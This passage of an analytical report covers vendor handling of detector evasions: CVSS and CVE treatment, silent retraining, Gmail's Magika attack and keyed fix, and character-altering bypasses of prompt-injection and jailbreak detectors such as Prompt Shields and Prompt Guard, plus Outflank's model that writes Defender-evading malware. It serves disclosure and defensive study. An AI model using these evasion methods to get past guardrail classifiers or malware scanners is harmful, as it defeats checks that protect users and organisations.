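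MITRE described the flaw as affecting the product "through 2019-09-08". That date is the day after the researchers' talk, so it probably comes from their disclosure rather than from a fix by Proofpoint. Proofpoint gave its releases numbers such as 8.14.2, so customers could not match the date to an installed version.

The catalogues also classify the flaw differently. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) lists the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", while AVID classes it as an adversarial example, an input designed to mislead a model. Neither label describes the leak of scores. The label matters because other sites use it to generate advice. *Proofpoint Email Protection Reverse Engineering Vulnerability* (2020), a page on the tracking site cvefeed.io, lists buffer overflows and database attacks among the methods attackers might use, neither of which involves copying a spam model.

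### From 9.1 to 3.7

Proofpoint gave the flaw a "Revised CVSS Score" of 3.7, which counts as low, without giving the earlier score. Readers can work out the earlier score from the change history on cvefeed.io. On 2 April 2020, the NVD rated the attack as easy, with a high loss of both confidentiality and integrity. Those ratings give a CVSS score of 9.1, which is critical. On 24 April, the NVD added a link to a page about the flaw on Proofpoint's site, and on 5 May it replaced its ratings with the ones that give 3.7.

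The order of events suggests that NIST accepted Proofpoint's argument, though the history records no reason for the change. MITRE added the same ratings to the CVE record in 2024. Proofpoint, NIST and MITRE now all list the flaw at 3.7, but these are probably not independent judgements.

The formula adds a number for how easy an attack is to a number for how much harm it does. Each rating has a fixed value. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a page on the site cvelogic, explains the ratings in plain words. The attacker can work over the internet, needs no account, and does not need a victim to click on anything. These ratings all push the score up. But the attack also depends on circumstances that the attacker does not control, so its complexity is high:

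ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 (over the internet) × 0.44 (high complexity) × 0.85 (no account) × 0.85 (no click) ≈ 2.2

On the harm side, the attacker learns some confidential information but changes no data and does not interrupt the service. A low loss of confidentiality has the value 0.22, and no loss has the value 0:

harm = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.4

The sum is about 3.63, and CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 3.7.

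Most of the drop from 9.1 came from the ratings for harm. Changing only those lowers the score to 5.3, and changing the attack complexity as well lowers it to 3.7. The higher complexity is reasonable, because the attacker needed a customer whose server returned bounce messages. The original rating for integrity is hard to defend. CVSS reserves "high" for cases such as an attacker being able to alter any data the product protects, and nobody could alter anything in Proofpoint's filter.

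The revised score, however, covers only the leak, not the harmful email that the leak is supposed to help deliver. When a filter misses such an email, the filter's stored data remain secret and unchanged and it keeps running, so a formula based on confidentiality, integrity and availability measures almost no impact. The damage comes later, on the recipient's computer or in the company's bank account, and only if the recipient believes the message.

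One could argue that a wrong verdict is itself a loss of integrity, since the NIST taxonomy described earlier classes evasion that way. Spring and colleagues mention that some standards bodies distinguish data integrity from system integrity, and suggest that machine-learning failures may justify finer distinctions of this kind. Rating integrity "low" instead of "none" would raise the score to 4.8, which is medium.

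### The same company's attachment flaw

Also that year, Proofpoint (2020) announced a parser flaw, CVE-2019-19680, in the same family of email products. An email with an unusual internal structure could carry a malicious attachment past the scanner. As with the spam model, the harm depended on what happened after the filter failed. Proofpoint noted that recipients would have to open the attachment to be affected, but this time it counted the damage the attachment could do as part of the harm.

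| | Spam model, NVD's first rating | Spam model, revised | Attachment flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of attack | low | high | low |
| Recipient must act | no | no | yes |
| Counts harm outside the product | no | no | yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | high | low | high |
| Loss of integrity | high | none | high |
| Loss of availability | none | none | high |
| Base score | 9.1 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
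| Score adjusted for available attacks and fixes | not given | 3.5 | 8.9 |

Proofpoint published only one score for the attachment flaw, 8.9. That score was lowered because a fix was available, so the fair comparison is with the adjusted score of 3.5. Before adjustment, the two scores were 9.6 and 3.7.

Some of the difference is justified. An attachment can take over a computer, while the spam finding concerned an engine that did not look for malware. But much of it comes from the decision to count harm outside the product for the attachment flaw and not for the spam finding. If Proofpoint had rated the spam finding the same way as the attachment flaw, except with high complexity, the score would have been 8.3. That would be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a well-worded email does the maximum damage. Assuming a low loss of confidentiality and integrity for the recipient, and no loss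 of availability, gives 4.7. The score can therefore range from low to high depending on what the scorer counts as harm.

In both cases Proofpoint reassured customers by pointing to its other layers of protection. It wrote that malware detection did not depend on the spam engine, and that spam filtering would still examine emails that exploited the attachment flaw. Each statement is sensible by itself, but if spam filtering helps defend against malicious attachments, then bypassing the spam filter weakens that defence too.

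In the codes that accompany its adjusted score of 3.5, Proofpoint acknowledged that working attack code existed, that the finding was confirmed, and that only a temporary fix was available. For the attachment flaw, it recorded an official fix, and it had released patches.

### When vendors reportedly did not care

Proofpoint argued its case in public, but in 2022 Sensity, a company that sells identity checks and deepfake detection, reported a more dismissive reaction from other vendors. It had tested products that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to verify new customers. Many of these include a liveness check, which uses a model to detect whether a real person is in front of the camera. Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* reported that Sensity's deepfakes passed all five of the active checks it tried, which require the user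 to move, and four of the five passive ones.

Sensity's chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, told the publication that the company had informed the vendors several months before releasing its report, and that they had played down or dismissed the results. He said they generally did not deny the vulnerability but argued that their clients would not be interested in a fix. Sensity's chief operating officer, Francesco Cavalli, told The Verge that the vendors had said "we do not care", according to Thalen's *Deepfakes can fool biometric checks used by banks, research finds*.

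If these accounts are accurate, some of the vendors went beyond downplaying as defined here. A vendor that tells a researcher its clients do not want a repair has accepted the finding without narrowing it and declined to act. That can be a commercial judgement, since a stricter check would also reject more genuine customers, but the people whose identities fraudsters use have no say in it.

Both accounts come from Sensity, which competed with the vendors it criticised and did not name them. Their replies are known only through Sensity's summary, which readers cannot check with the vendors. Sensity's test results are more credible than its account of the replies because independent researchers found similar weaknesses. In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested liveness services from six cloud vendors and found that most did not check for deepfakes.

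An outsider can check a vendor's claim by testing the service. One vendor advertised that its service compared a speaker's lip movements with the sound, but when the researchers submitted videos in which the lips did not move, the service accepted them.

The vendors in this study reacted better than those in Sensity's account. They acknowledged the findings, and one announced that it was working on deepfake detection. This may be because Li and colleagues were academics and not competitors, or because they dealt with different companies. Like Sensity, Li and colleagues did not name the vendors, so a bank could not tell from either report whether its own supplier had accepted the problem or dismissed it.

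## Added signatures and unannounced retraining

A vendor can stop a reported bypass without telling anyone. This is difficult with most software because customers install each fix as a new version, which they can compare with the old one. But security vendors change their products constantly. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and a new rule that blocks a researcher's samples looks like any other to outsiders.

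When the model runs on the vendor's servers, customers send in a file or a prompt and receive a verdict. The vendor can replace the model between requests without customers installing anything or seeing a version number change. Cylance changed its cloud scoring within three days in 2019, and customers knew only because the company announced it.

A vendor can fix a bypass silently without meaning to hide anything. VirusTotal shares the files it receives with antivirus companies, so a vendor's automatic systems may add a signature for a sample that a researcher uploads before anyone at the vendor has read the researcher's report. Routine retraining can also close a bypass that nobody at the vendor knew about.

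### The argument over silence

Speed is an argument for delaying a public notice, but not for staying silent, because the vendor can publish the notice after the fix. A vendor can send out a signature within minutes, whereas someone has to write the notice, check it and perhaps agree the wording with the researcher.

Vendors can also argue that a notice helps attackers. It might draw attention to a bypass that still works on computers that have not updated, though this hardly applies to a hosted service, where every customer gets the repair at once. If the notice listed the features the vendor had removed, attackers could also guess which ones the model still uses. A vendor could avoid this by giving the dates and the affected product but leaving out the method. Anyone already using the bypass will learn of the repair anyway when their files are blocked.

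Even a good detector misses thousands of files, so expecting vendors to announce every error would be unreasonable. The case for an announcement is much stronger when a bypass works on most malware, as Skylight's did against Cylance.

Customers need to know when a bypass worked so they can check what got through. If a company learns that its mail filter passed a certain kind of altered document between 1 March and 20 April, it can rescan the attachments it received in those weeks. If the vendor repairs the filter without telling anyone, the company has no reason to look, and researchers cannot tell whether a later test examines the old model or the repaired one.

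Other vendors also learn nothing from a silent fix, although their products may have the same weakness. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tried twelve ways of altering characters on detectors from several companies. One of the twelve got every malicious prompt past every detector they tried it on. Vendors can warn each other about shared weaknesses. By the time Microsoft publicised an attack on chatbots that it called Skeleton Key, it had told other AI providers and was blocking the attack with Prompt Shields, its own detector for malicious prompts.

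### Testing a repair from outside

An outsider can often tell whether a vendor added a signature or changed its model by testing files the vendor has not received. Suppose a researcher has 20 altered malware files that all pass a scanner. Before reporting them, the researcher uses the same method on other malware to make 400 more and splits these randomly into two halves. The researcher scans the first 200 immediately, and 170 pass. The researcher keeps the other 200 on their own computer, because a vendor can add signatures for any file it receives. The researcher also scans 2,000 clean files, and the scanner wrongly blocks 10.

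Thirty days after the report, the researcher scans the 20 reported files again, along with the 200 unused variants and the same 2,000 clean files. The table gives four possible results.

| Likeliest explanation | Reported files that pass (20 before) | Fresh variants that pass (170 of 200 before) | Clean files blocked (10 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20 | 168 | 10 |
| Signatures for the reported files | 0 | 168 | 10 |
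| Changed model, or a broad signature | 0 | 30 | 11 |
| Lower threshold, or retraining with more false alarms | 0 | 30 | 60 |

The difference between 168 and 170 is not meaningful, because with two samples of this size, chance could easily move the count by 14 in either direction. The researcher should look for a fall to below about 156. If the product blocks all the reported files but still passes 168 fresh variants, the vendor has almost certainly blocked only the samples it was sent. It may still be preparing a new model, which takes much longer than a signature, so the researcher should keep some variants for a third test.

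If only 30 of the 200 variants pass, the vendor has done more than block the reported files. The share that gets through has fallen from 85% to 15%, give or take about five percentage points. But a broad signature could explain this drop, for instance one that matches text the method adds to every file.

The clean files help separate these explanations. Suppose the product now blocks 11 of them. If these are the original 10 and one more, a signature is more likely, because it doesn't change verdicts on unrelated files. If they are only 4 of the original 10 and 7 others, the vendor has probably retrained the model, which shifts many scores at once. If the product blocks 60 clean files, a lower threshold could explain this only if they include all of the original 10, since lowering a threshold never unblocks a file.

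None of these results would prove that the report caused the change, because vendors retrain anyway. For comparison, the researcher could prepare a second set of files using an evasion method that nobody has reported. If the share of files that pass has fallen from 85% to 15% for the reported method but only from 60% to 58% for the unreported one, the vendor probably aimed the repair at the reported method. If both shares have fallen sharply, routine retraining is a better explanation.

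The test also cannot reliably detect small rises in false alarms. A product that blocks 0.1% of clean files would block about 2 of the 2,000, and an increase to 4 could be chance. With 50,000 clean files, the same doubling would be a rise from 50 to 100, which is much less likely to be chance.

### Gmail's file-type model

The most detailed public account of a repair to a hosted detector is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, working at Google and Google DeepMind, attacked Gmail's attachment scanning with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures. A model called Magika then helps identify the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but if it gets the type wrong,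 Gmail may send the file to a scanner that looks for the wrong things.

Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used a model with identical weights, so attackers could test their changes on an exact copy. Magika's developers had acknowledged that they did not design it to resist attack, but Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than the older tools. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. By changing 13 of those bytes, the researchers made it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats without breaking the files.

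The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, and the share of malware that would have got through Gmail is unknown. The researchers tested the whole system by sending one malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect and had to remove its file extension, so a recipient's computer might not open it.

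Nasr and colleagues then tested several repairs, including plain retraining. They found that it gave only modest protection.

| Model under attack | What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Magika | an exact copy | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained from a new random start | one imitation model | 10 | 35% |
| Repaired version | 512 imitation models | 50 | 20% |

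After retraining, an attack developed on one imitation of the model worked on 35% of files, but attackers who trained several imitations did nearly as well as they would have with an exact copy. If a vendor silently retrains in this way, the researcher's samples may stop working even though the method still works. Training the model on altered files so that it withstood 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training for 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Larger changes still fooled the model.

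Google instead adopted a fix that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard cipher. Without the key, attackers cannot easily build a good imitation of the model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

The fall from 90% to 20% occurred partly because the model changed and partly because the attacker no longer had an exact copy of it. It is a fair measure of what an outsider can do, since outsiders no longer have that copy. Google's repair mainly made the model harder to copy. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the new model, or someone able to send it a very large number of test files, could still fool it.

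The paper states in one place that the original attacks are "unlikely to remain effective" and in another that none of them still work. The researchers worked with the Gmail team and were in a good position to know, but no outside test confirms either statement. The paper also gives no date for the repair, so a company that uses Gmail cannot work out which old attachments to rescan. Google avoided helping attackers by making the repair before publishing, and including the date would have done it little harm.

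Other organisations that use the public version of Magika do not get this protection automatically, because it depends on a secret key. Google released the code for the defence but not its training data, so these organisations would have to train their own model.

### Detectors for malicious prompts

Several companies offer models that screen what people type into a chatbot for prompt injections, which are meant to make the chatbot follow an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaks, which are meant to make it ignore its safety rules. Microsoft runs its detector, Prompt Shields, on its own servers, while Meta lets developers download Prompt Guard and run it themselves. This difference affected how each company could respond to a bypass.

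*Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, by the British security company Mindgard, gives a timeline of Microsoft's response. On 4 March 2024, Mindgard reported a bypass of Microsoft's filter for harmful text, and Microsoft acknowledged it three days later. On 6 June, Mindgard reported a similar bypass of Prompt Shields. In its tests, four of the five ways of altering characters cut detection by 78% to 100%, while the fifth increased it. By 18 June, Microsoft had rated the issue as moderate and planned fixes in upcoming updates. Mindgard says Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations" by October.

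The timeline comes from Mindgard and includes no version number or new test results. Figures published later do not establish how well the mitigations worked. In an April 2025 paper, Hackett and colleagues, most of whom worked at Mindgard, found that after characters were altered, Prompt Shields missed 72% of prompt injections and 60% of jailbreaks. They do not say when they ran these tests. They used a different chatbot from the one in Mindgard's earlier report, so at least some of the tests were probably new, but even those may predate October 2024. Prompt Shields also missed about 41% of the unaltered prompt injections, so the alterations account for only part of the 72%.

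Detectors with public version numbers are easier to compare. Hackett and colleagues tested two versions of a Protect AI detector, released in November 2023 and April 2024. The older version missed 77% of prompt injections with altered characters. The newer one missed 20%, only about four points more than it missed without alterations. The researchers began notifying vendors in February 2024, but there is no evidence that this led to the new version.

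In July 2024, soon after Meta released its detector Prompt Guard, the security company Robust Intelligence reported that it recognised all 450 malicious prompts in a test set but missed 449 of them after a trivial change to how the text was written. According to the company's post, *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), Meta acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix. The copy that Cisco published after acquiring the company states that Meta "fixed it", but gives no date or version for the fix and reports no retest.

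Meta released a new version of Prompt Guard in 2025. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes changes to how the model divides text into pieces, which should make it more resistant to inserted spaces like those Robust Intelligence had used. Meta also trained the new version on attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. In Meta's test, the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. However, Meta attributes most of this gain to a new training objective, so the gain does not show how well the new version handles altered text. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) found that some malicious prompts with other alterations still passed, but it tested too few to estimate how many would.

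Meta could not have replaced the copies that developers had already downloaded. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* tells developers to migrate to the new version, but some may not have noticed, and those who have not migrated remain exposed. The data for the old model, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, list about 4.5 million downloads. The same data record a change to the old model's files on 12 November 2025, so the count was taken after the new version's release. It does not show how many people use the model, because the data do not state the period covered and automated systems can download a model repeatedly.

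Reports about Prompt Guard continued in 2025, and Meta's response to them is less clear. Mindgard told Meta about a bypass on 11 March and published it two days later, and its *Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion* (2025) lists no reply. The Turkish retailer Trendyol reported another bypass on 5 May, after half of its 100 test inputs got past Meta's Llama Firewall, which includes Prompt Guard. Cyber Security News wrote that Meta had closed the report as "informative" by 3 June, without paying a bounty. Companies commonly use this label for findings they do not plan to treat as vulnerabilities. Meta could still use the examples to train a later model, and it invites reports for that purpose.

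Smaller projects leave even less of a record. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes how its researchers notified the developers of Rebuff, an open-source prompt-injection detector, of problems in two of its checks. They emailed the developers about one check's weak performance and used a public GitHub page to report the other's poor handling of errors and input. Their disclosure note mentions no reply.

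Vendors sometimes don't respond because researchers haven't contacted them. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested the built-in safeguards of chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without telling the companies before publication, on the grounds that the attacks used well-known approaches and revealed no new technical flaw.

### Commercial malware detectors

Microsoft's response to a prominent 2025 attack on its antivirus software is unknown. Outflank, a company that tests organisations' defences, trained a small language model by trial and error to write malicious programs that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint would not detect. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that the model succeeded about 8% of the time after three months of work and roughly $1,500 in training costs. Outflank then released the model publicly, according to its *Training Specialist Models*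 (2025).

Signatures for individual files would do little against a model that can keep writing new files. Microsoft may have retrained its detector, added rules for how such programs behave, or done nothing in particular. It is not known to have replied publicly, and the lack of a reply is not evidence of an unannounced fix.

Academic papers often make it impossible to check for an unannounced fix, because they hide product names. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) reported how well nine leading antivirus products detected altered malware, but called them AV1 to AV9. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) did the same with nine products, which its most effective attack evaded between 19% and 67% of the time. Readers can't tell whether AV1 is the same product in both papers. Hiding the names avoids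 pointing attackers to the weakest product, but it also keeps that product's customers from learning that they are affected.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) named the five products it evaded, which came from McAfee, Comodo, ClamAV, Kaspersky and Microsoft. Researchers can therefore retest these products to see whether the vendors have since repaired their detectors, even without a statement from them.

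The record of a vendor's response can be much clearer when the flaw is conventional. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) examined how some products look up information over the internet. After the researchers contacted the vendors, McAfee published a vulnerability report and an update, and Team Cymru changed its documentation to recommend a safer connection.

Researchers can also decide in advance how long they will wait for an answer. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) describes contacting developers within 48 hours of confirming a flaw that could crash or blind malware-analysis tools, and giving them 90 days. If the developers did not reply, disputed the flaw or offered no date for a fix, the researchers published after the 90 days.

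## When a detection bypass gets a CVE number

Under the CVE Program's rules, a bypass of a machine-learning detector usually should not get a CVE ID, the catalogue number people use to identify a specific flaw.

The CVE program's general definition of a vulnerability leaves unclear whether an evasion counts. One part covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which an evasion fits badly for the same reason that Proofpoint's finding was hard to score. The other part covers conditions that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. If an antivirus product's implicit policy is that malware should not get through, every missed file violates it. Even a good detector misses thousands of files, and nobody wants a CVE entry for each one. The CVE program therefore has a separate rule for detection, which it changed in August 2026.

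### How the rule changed

Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) had no rule on assigning IDs to detection bypasses. It adopted no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CNAs, the organisations that assign IDs. If a product's owner considered something a vulnerability, other CNAs had to accept that. CNAs should treat an issue as a vulnerability if it violated the product's security policy, and could do so if it only had a negative impact. A glossary described a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic", such as code, which people typically repair by changing code. This description fits learned detectors poorly, because their errors mostly lie in their weights, but CNAs were free to ignore it.

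The program began rewriting these rules in mid-2022 and ended with two weeks of public comment, according to its announcement to members. Version 4.0 took effect in August 2024. In rule 4.1.7, the program advised CNAs not to count detection bypasses as vulnerabilities, except in cases such as when a product misses a particular pattern that its vendor explicitly claimed it detects. The program kept this wording in version 4.1.0, which applied from May 2025.

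Version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026. Under its rule 4.1.6, a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or someone finds a specific vulnerability in an implementation of it. Exploit mitigations are defences that make other flaws harder to use, for instance by loading a program at unpredictable memory addresses.

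| Version | In effect from | Detection bypasses | When a vendor calls its own flaw a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | March 2020 | no rule | other CNAs must agree |
| 4.0 and 4.1.0 | August 2024 | should not count, unless e.g. the product claims to detect a specific pattern | other CNAs should agree |
| 4.2.0 | August 2026 | should not count, unless e.g. the technique is fundamentally ineffective or an implementation has a specific vulnerability | other CNAs should agree |

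The old exception depended on what the vendor had promised, so a vendor could avoid CVE IDs by promising less, whereas the new ones depend on how the product works. This difference may be why the CVE Program changed the rule, although it has not said so. The program requires a transparent, documented process for such changes, but the revision history explains this one only as an effort to "clarify detection and exploit mitigation bypass", which suggests the program saw it as a better wording of the same policy. The change came five months after CERT/CC had to withdraw a CVE ID for a detection bypass, the "Zombie ZIP" case described below, but nothing in the revision history connects the two.

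### What the exceptions cover

A company might sell a mail filter whose manual promises to block every outgoing message that contains a payment-card number, but the filter misses numbers with a certain kind of space between the digits. Under the 2024 rule this is a vulnerability, because the vendor claimed to detect a specific pattern and the product failed to do so. If the manual had promised only to "reduce the risk of data leaks", the same fault would not have met the rule's exception for specific detection claims. Under the 2026 rule the manual matters much less. A CNA would look for a specific fault in the filter, such as a routine that should remove spaces but overlooks one kind, and would find it in both cases.

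Vendors of learned detectors seldom promise to detect a particular pattern. They more often claim to stop a high percentage of malware, or to stop previously unseen malware, and a single miss does not contradict either claim. The 2024 exception therefore suited signature-based detectors better than learned ones.

The 2026 exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques has no threshold and leaves unclear what a CNA should measure. In Robust Intelligence's test, Meta's original Prompt Guard was effective against plain malicious prompts but almost useless after a trivial change to them. If "technique" means that version of the detector, a CNA could reasonably call it ineffective. If it means the whole approach of screening prompts with a small model, the CNA would have to conclude that no such model could work, and one test is not enough to establish that.

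The exception for a specific vulnerability in an implementation is easier to apply to a parser than to a model, because a programmer can point to the faulty code in a parser. The exception is also somewhat circular, since a CNA must already have decided that the fault is a vulnerability before applying it. In the invented detector described earlier, the padded malware got through because each familiar phrase lowered the score by half a point. One could call that half-point weight a specific fault, but every evasion of that model works through one weight or another. If a badly chosen weight is enough, the exception covers nearly everything the rule is meant to exclude.

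Counting such flaws would also be difficult. CNAs should give separate IDs to flaws that a vendor can fix independently, and a single ID when they are unsure. Retraining changes many verdicts at once, so a vendor often cannot fix one evasion without affecting others. A CNA that accepted evasions would probably have to give one ID to a whole family of them, such as all that rely on added text.

### Whose opinion counts

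The vendor usually has the right of first refusal over a CVE ID, but its admission of a flaw carries more weight than its denial. Under rule 4.1.1, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, but no equivalent rule covers a supplier's determination that it has none.

For a detection bypass, this can conflict with rule 4.1.6. If a vendor calls an evasion of its detector a vulnerability, a CNA should accept that under one rule but should normally decline to count the evasion as a vulnerability under the other. Both rules are recommendations, so the CNA has to choose. Following the vendor seems more sensible, because CVE IDs exist to help people communicate about flaws, and the vendor is already telling its customers about one.

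Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide whether to assign a CVE ID based solely on the type of technology, such as machine learning or cloud services. This was a change for cloud services. The CVE Program's 2020 rules barred a CNA from assigning an ID for someone else's service if customers did not control it. The service's owner could assign one, but only if customers or other companies had to act on the flaw. According to the dates in VulDB's *CNA Rules*, the 2020 rules still applied when Mindgard reported its bypass of Microsoft's hosted Prompt Shields in June 2024, so no outside CNA could have assigned that bypass an ID.

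Rule 4.2.3 makes less difference for machine learning than it seems to. A CNA may not reject a report because the detector is a trained model, but it may reject one because detection is inherently imperfect, which is true of every trained model. Detection by signatures and handwritten rules is also imperfect, so the rule on detection doesn't single out machine learning.

Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This makes the rule on detection less strict in doubtful cases. Ordinary evasions should still get no ID, because the decision is clear. But if researchers make a serious case that a detector is fundamentally ineffective, the CNA should assign an ID even if it is not convinced, as long as it cannot reject the argument. The CVE Program also advises CNAs to consult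 others about unusual decisions, and it must consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about a type of issue.

### Why silent fixes have no number

A CNA must not assign an ID to a flaw it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone is expected to publish it. If it assigns an ID and nobody discloses the flaw, it must reject the ID. These rules keep uninformative entries out of the public catalogue, but they also mean that a flaw fixed silently is not described there.

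Suppose a vendor finds in its own tests that its detector misses most malware with a certain kind of padding. It retrains the model in March and tells nobody. As long as nobody else is about to publish the finding, the vendor is not allowed to assign a CVE ID. If a researcher who noticed the same weakness publishes it in June, a CNA could then assign an ID to a flaw that the vendor fixed three months earlier. Without the researcher's publication, customers would have no CVE entry to find.

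Under rule 4.2.2.2, CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. When a vendor repairs a hosted detector, its customers may still need to rescan files that the old model passed, which seems to count as a need to act.

But this rule applies only after the vendor has decided that a vulnerability exists, and rule 4.1.6 gives the vendor a good reason to decide that none does. A vendor can therefore retrain its model in response to a serious bypass, tell nobody and still comply with the program's rules. Customers who compare products by their CVE records may end up preferring the vendor that discloses less.

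### AI companies as numbering authorities

AI systems now find many more flaws than people did, and the CVE Program is trying to keep up. Participants at a July 2026 forum described rising workloads at every stage, from checking reports to assigning IDs (CVE Program, 2026). Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can become CNAs for the vulnerabilities they discover. The companies must supply reproducible evidence and have people validate the findings.

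The trial gives AI companies little power over the large security vendors, because an AI company may not assign an ID for a product whose supplier is itself a CNA. For other suppliers' products, it may assign one 72 hours after making contact if no other CNA has done so. A small company that develops a prompt-injection detector and is not a CNA would therefore have three days to choose a CNA before an AI company could publish its own record.

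The ordinary CVE rules still apply during the pilot, including rule 4.1.6 on detection. That rule matters because AI can produce evasions in bulk. Outflank's model, for example, could in principle have generated hundreds of files that evade Microsoft Defender. Without the rule, the CVE program might have to decide how to number them. Participants should also not assign IDs to flaws that attackers could reach only in unsupported or unrealistic installations.

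### Parser flaws with IDs

CNAs have assigned CVE IDs to coding errors in scanners for more than twenty years. SC Media's *‘Zombie ZIP’ slips malware past 98% of antivirus engines* describes an early example, CVE-2004-0935, which let a compressed file with false zeros in its header get past ESET's antivirus software. The flaw is rated high severity, with a CVSS version 2 score of 7.5.

In 2012 the computer scientists Suman Jana and Vitaly Shmatikov reported 45 ways to evade antivirus scanners by exploiting how they processed files, and tested them on 36 products. Some caused a scanner to misidentify a file's type. Others relied on a scanner reading a file differently from the program that later opened it. The malicious code did not have to change. These findings received a series of CVE IDs.

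Symantec's CVE-2018-12238 is less clearly a parser flaw. The company described it as a bypass in which an attacker altered a file to avoid detection by one of its antivirus engines, which relied on signatures. That resembles an ordinary evasion, which the later rules would normally exclude. But Symantec assigned the ID for its own products, and every version of the rules since 2020 would have given other CNAs reason to accept its judgement.

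Most parser flaws fit the CVE system well. A vendor can correct the code, release a numbered version with the fix and tell customers to install it, usually without changing the verdict on unrelated files. The product also failed at a definite task, such as unpacking a compressed file. To the customer, though, a parser flaw and an evasion of the model can look the same, because in both cases the scanner passes a harmful file that works when someone opens it.

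### Zombie ZIP

In a 2026 case that involved a parser and no learned model, the decisive question was whether the file works when someone opens it. Chris Aziz of Bombadil Systems found that scanners relied on a label in the header of a ZIP archive. If the label falsely stated that the contents were uncompressed, the scanners examined the compressed data as if it were the original file and recognised nothing. SC Media reported that 50 of 51 antivirus engines on VirusTotal missed the test file for the method, which Aziz called Zombie ZIP. Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reported that around 60 of 63 still missed it in tests about a week after publication, and that the company's own products detected it.

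Aziz reported the method to CERT/CC, which reserved the ID CVE-2026-0866 on 12 January. It notified 28 vendors that day and Cisco two days later. Cisco replied on 24 February that its scanner ClamAV could not read such archives. It said this was "not considered a vulnerability, but rather, a hardening suggestion", which it would consider for future releases. CERT/CC published its note on 9 March without a statement from any of the other 28 vendors.

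The CVE record followed a day later. Tenable's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) preserves its original description, which stated that ordinary extraction tools "may or may not reveal the hidden payload". CERT/CC had evidently published before determining whether they would.

The method is more useful to an attacker if Windows can open the archive normally, because a victim would then only have to double-click an attachment that the scanner had passed. According to SC Media, attackers had done something similar earlier in the year with the Gootloader malware, sending damaged ZIP files that the popular tools 7-Zip and WinRAR could not open but the built-in Windows tool could. If only a special program can open the archive, the attacker first has to get that program onto the victim's computer and run it there.

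Critics soon pointed out that Zombie ZIP needed a special program to unpack it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, called the method "more sort of a curiosity", because an attacker who can run such a program on a victim's computer could simply send encrypted malware instead. TechSpot reported that some malware analysts compared the archive to a password-protected one, which scanners also cannot read. Malwarebytes added that antivirus software could still detect the special program, as well as known malware once it had been unpacked.

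CERT/CC came to agree after further tests showed that the tools built into Windows and Linux could not open the archives. According to GCVE (2026), a catalogue that republishes CVE data, CERT/CC rejected the ID on 18 March, eight days after its publication. On 24 March it made its last revision to the note, which is now titled as a retraction. The ID is still marked "rejected" and, like other rejected IDs, stays in the catalogue with an explanation, so that anyone who finds it in an old article can see that it is no longer valid. The data behind the note, which Tyzenhaus (2026) wrote for CERT/CC, now list no CVE ID.

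The two explanations differ slightly. In the note, CERT/CC wrote that the method does not "meaningfully violate any implicit or explicit security boundaries". That is reasonable, because the danger comes from running the special program, which the archive does not make any easier. In the rejected record, as GCVE reproduces it, CERT/CC wrote that the method "does not bypass or impact any implicit or explicit security controls". That goes too far, because an antivirus scanner is a security control and CERT/CC's own note describes how the method gets past it.

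Aziz argued, as quoted by Malwarebytes, that "security controls assert 'no malware present' while malware is present". This has some force for mail gateways, which may never see the unpacked file. A gateway can recognise a password-protected archive and hold it back, whereas it might pass a mislabelled one as scanned and clean. But according to the original record, many products would flag the archive as corrupted, which gives an administrator a reason to block it.

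Detecting the mislabelled archives is also easy. The security researcher Didier Stevens pointed out that the header gives the size of the contents before and after compression, and if these differ, the contents must be compressed. A vendor could add this check as a handwritten rule without changing any model. Even after the retraction, CERT/CC advised vendors to consider warning customers about such archives. Its position is now close to Cisco's, which is that vendors should probably improve their scanners but the problem doesn't need a CVE ID.

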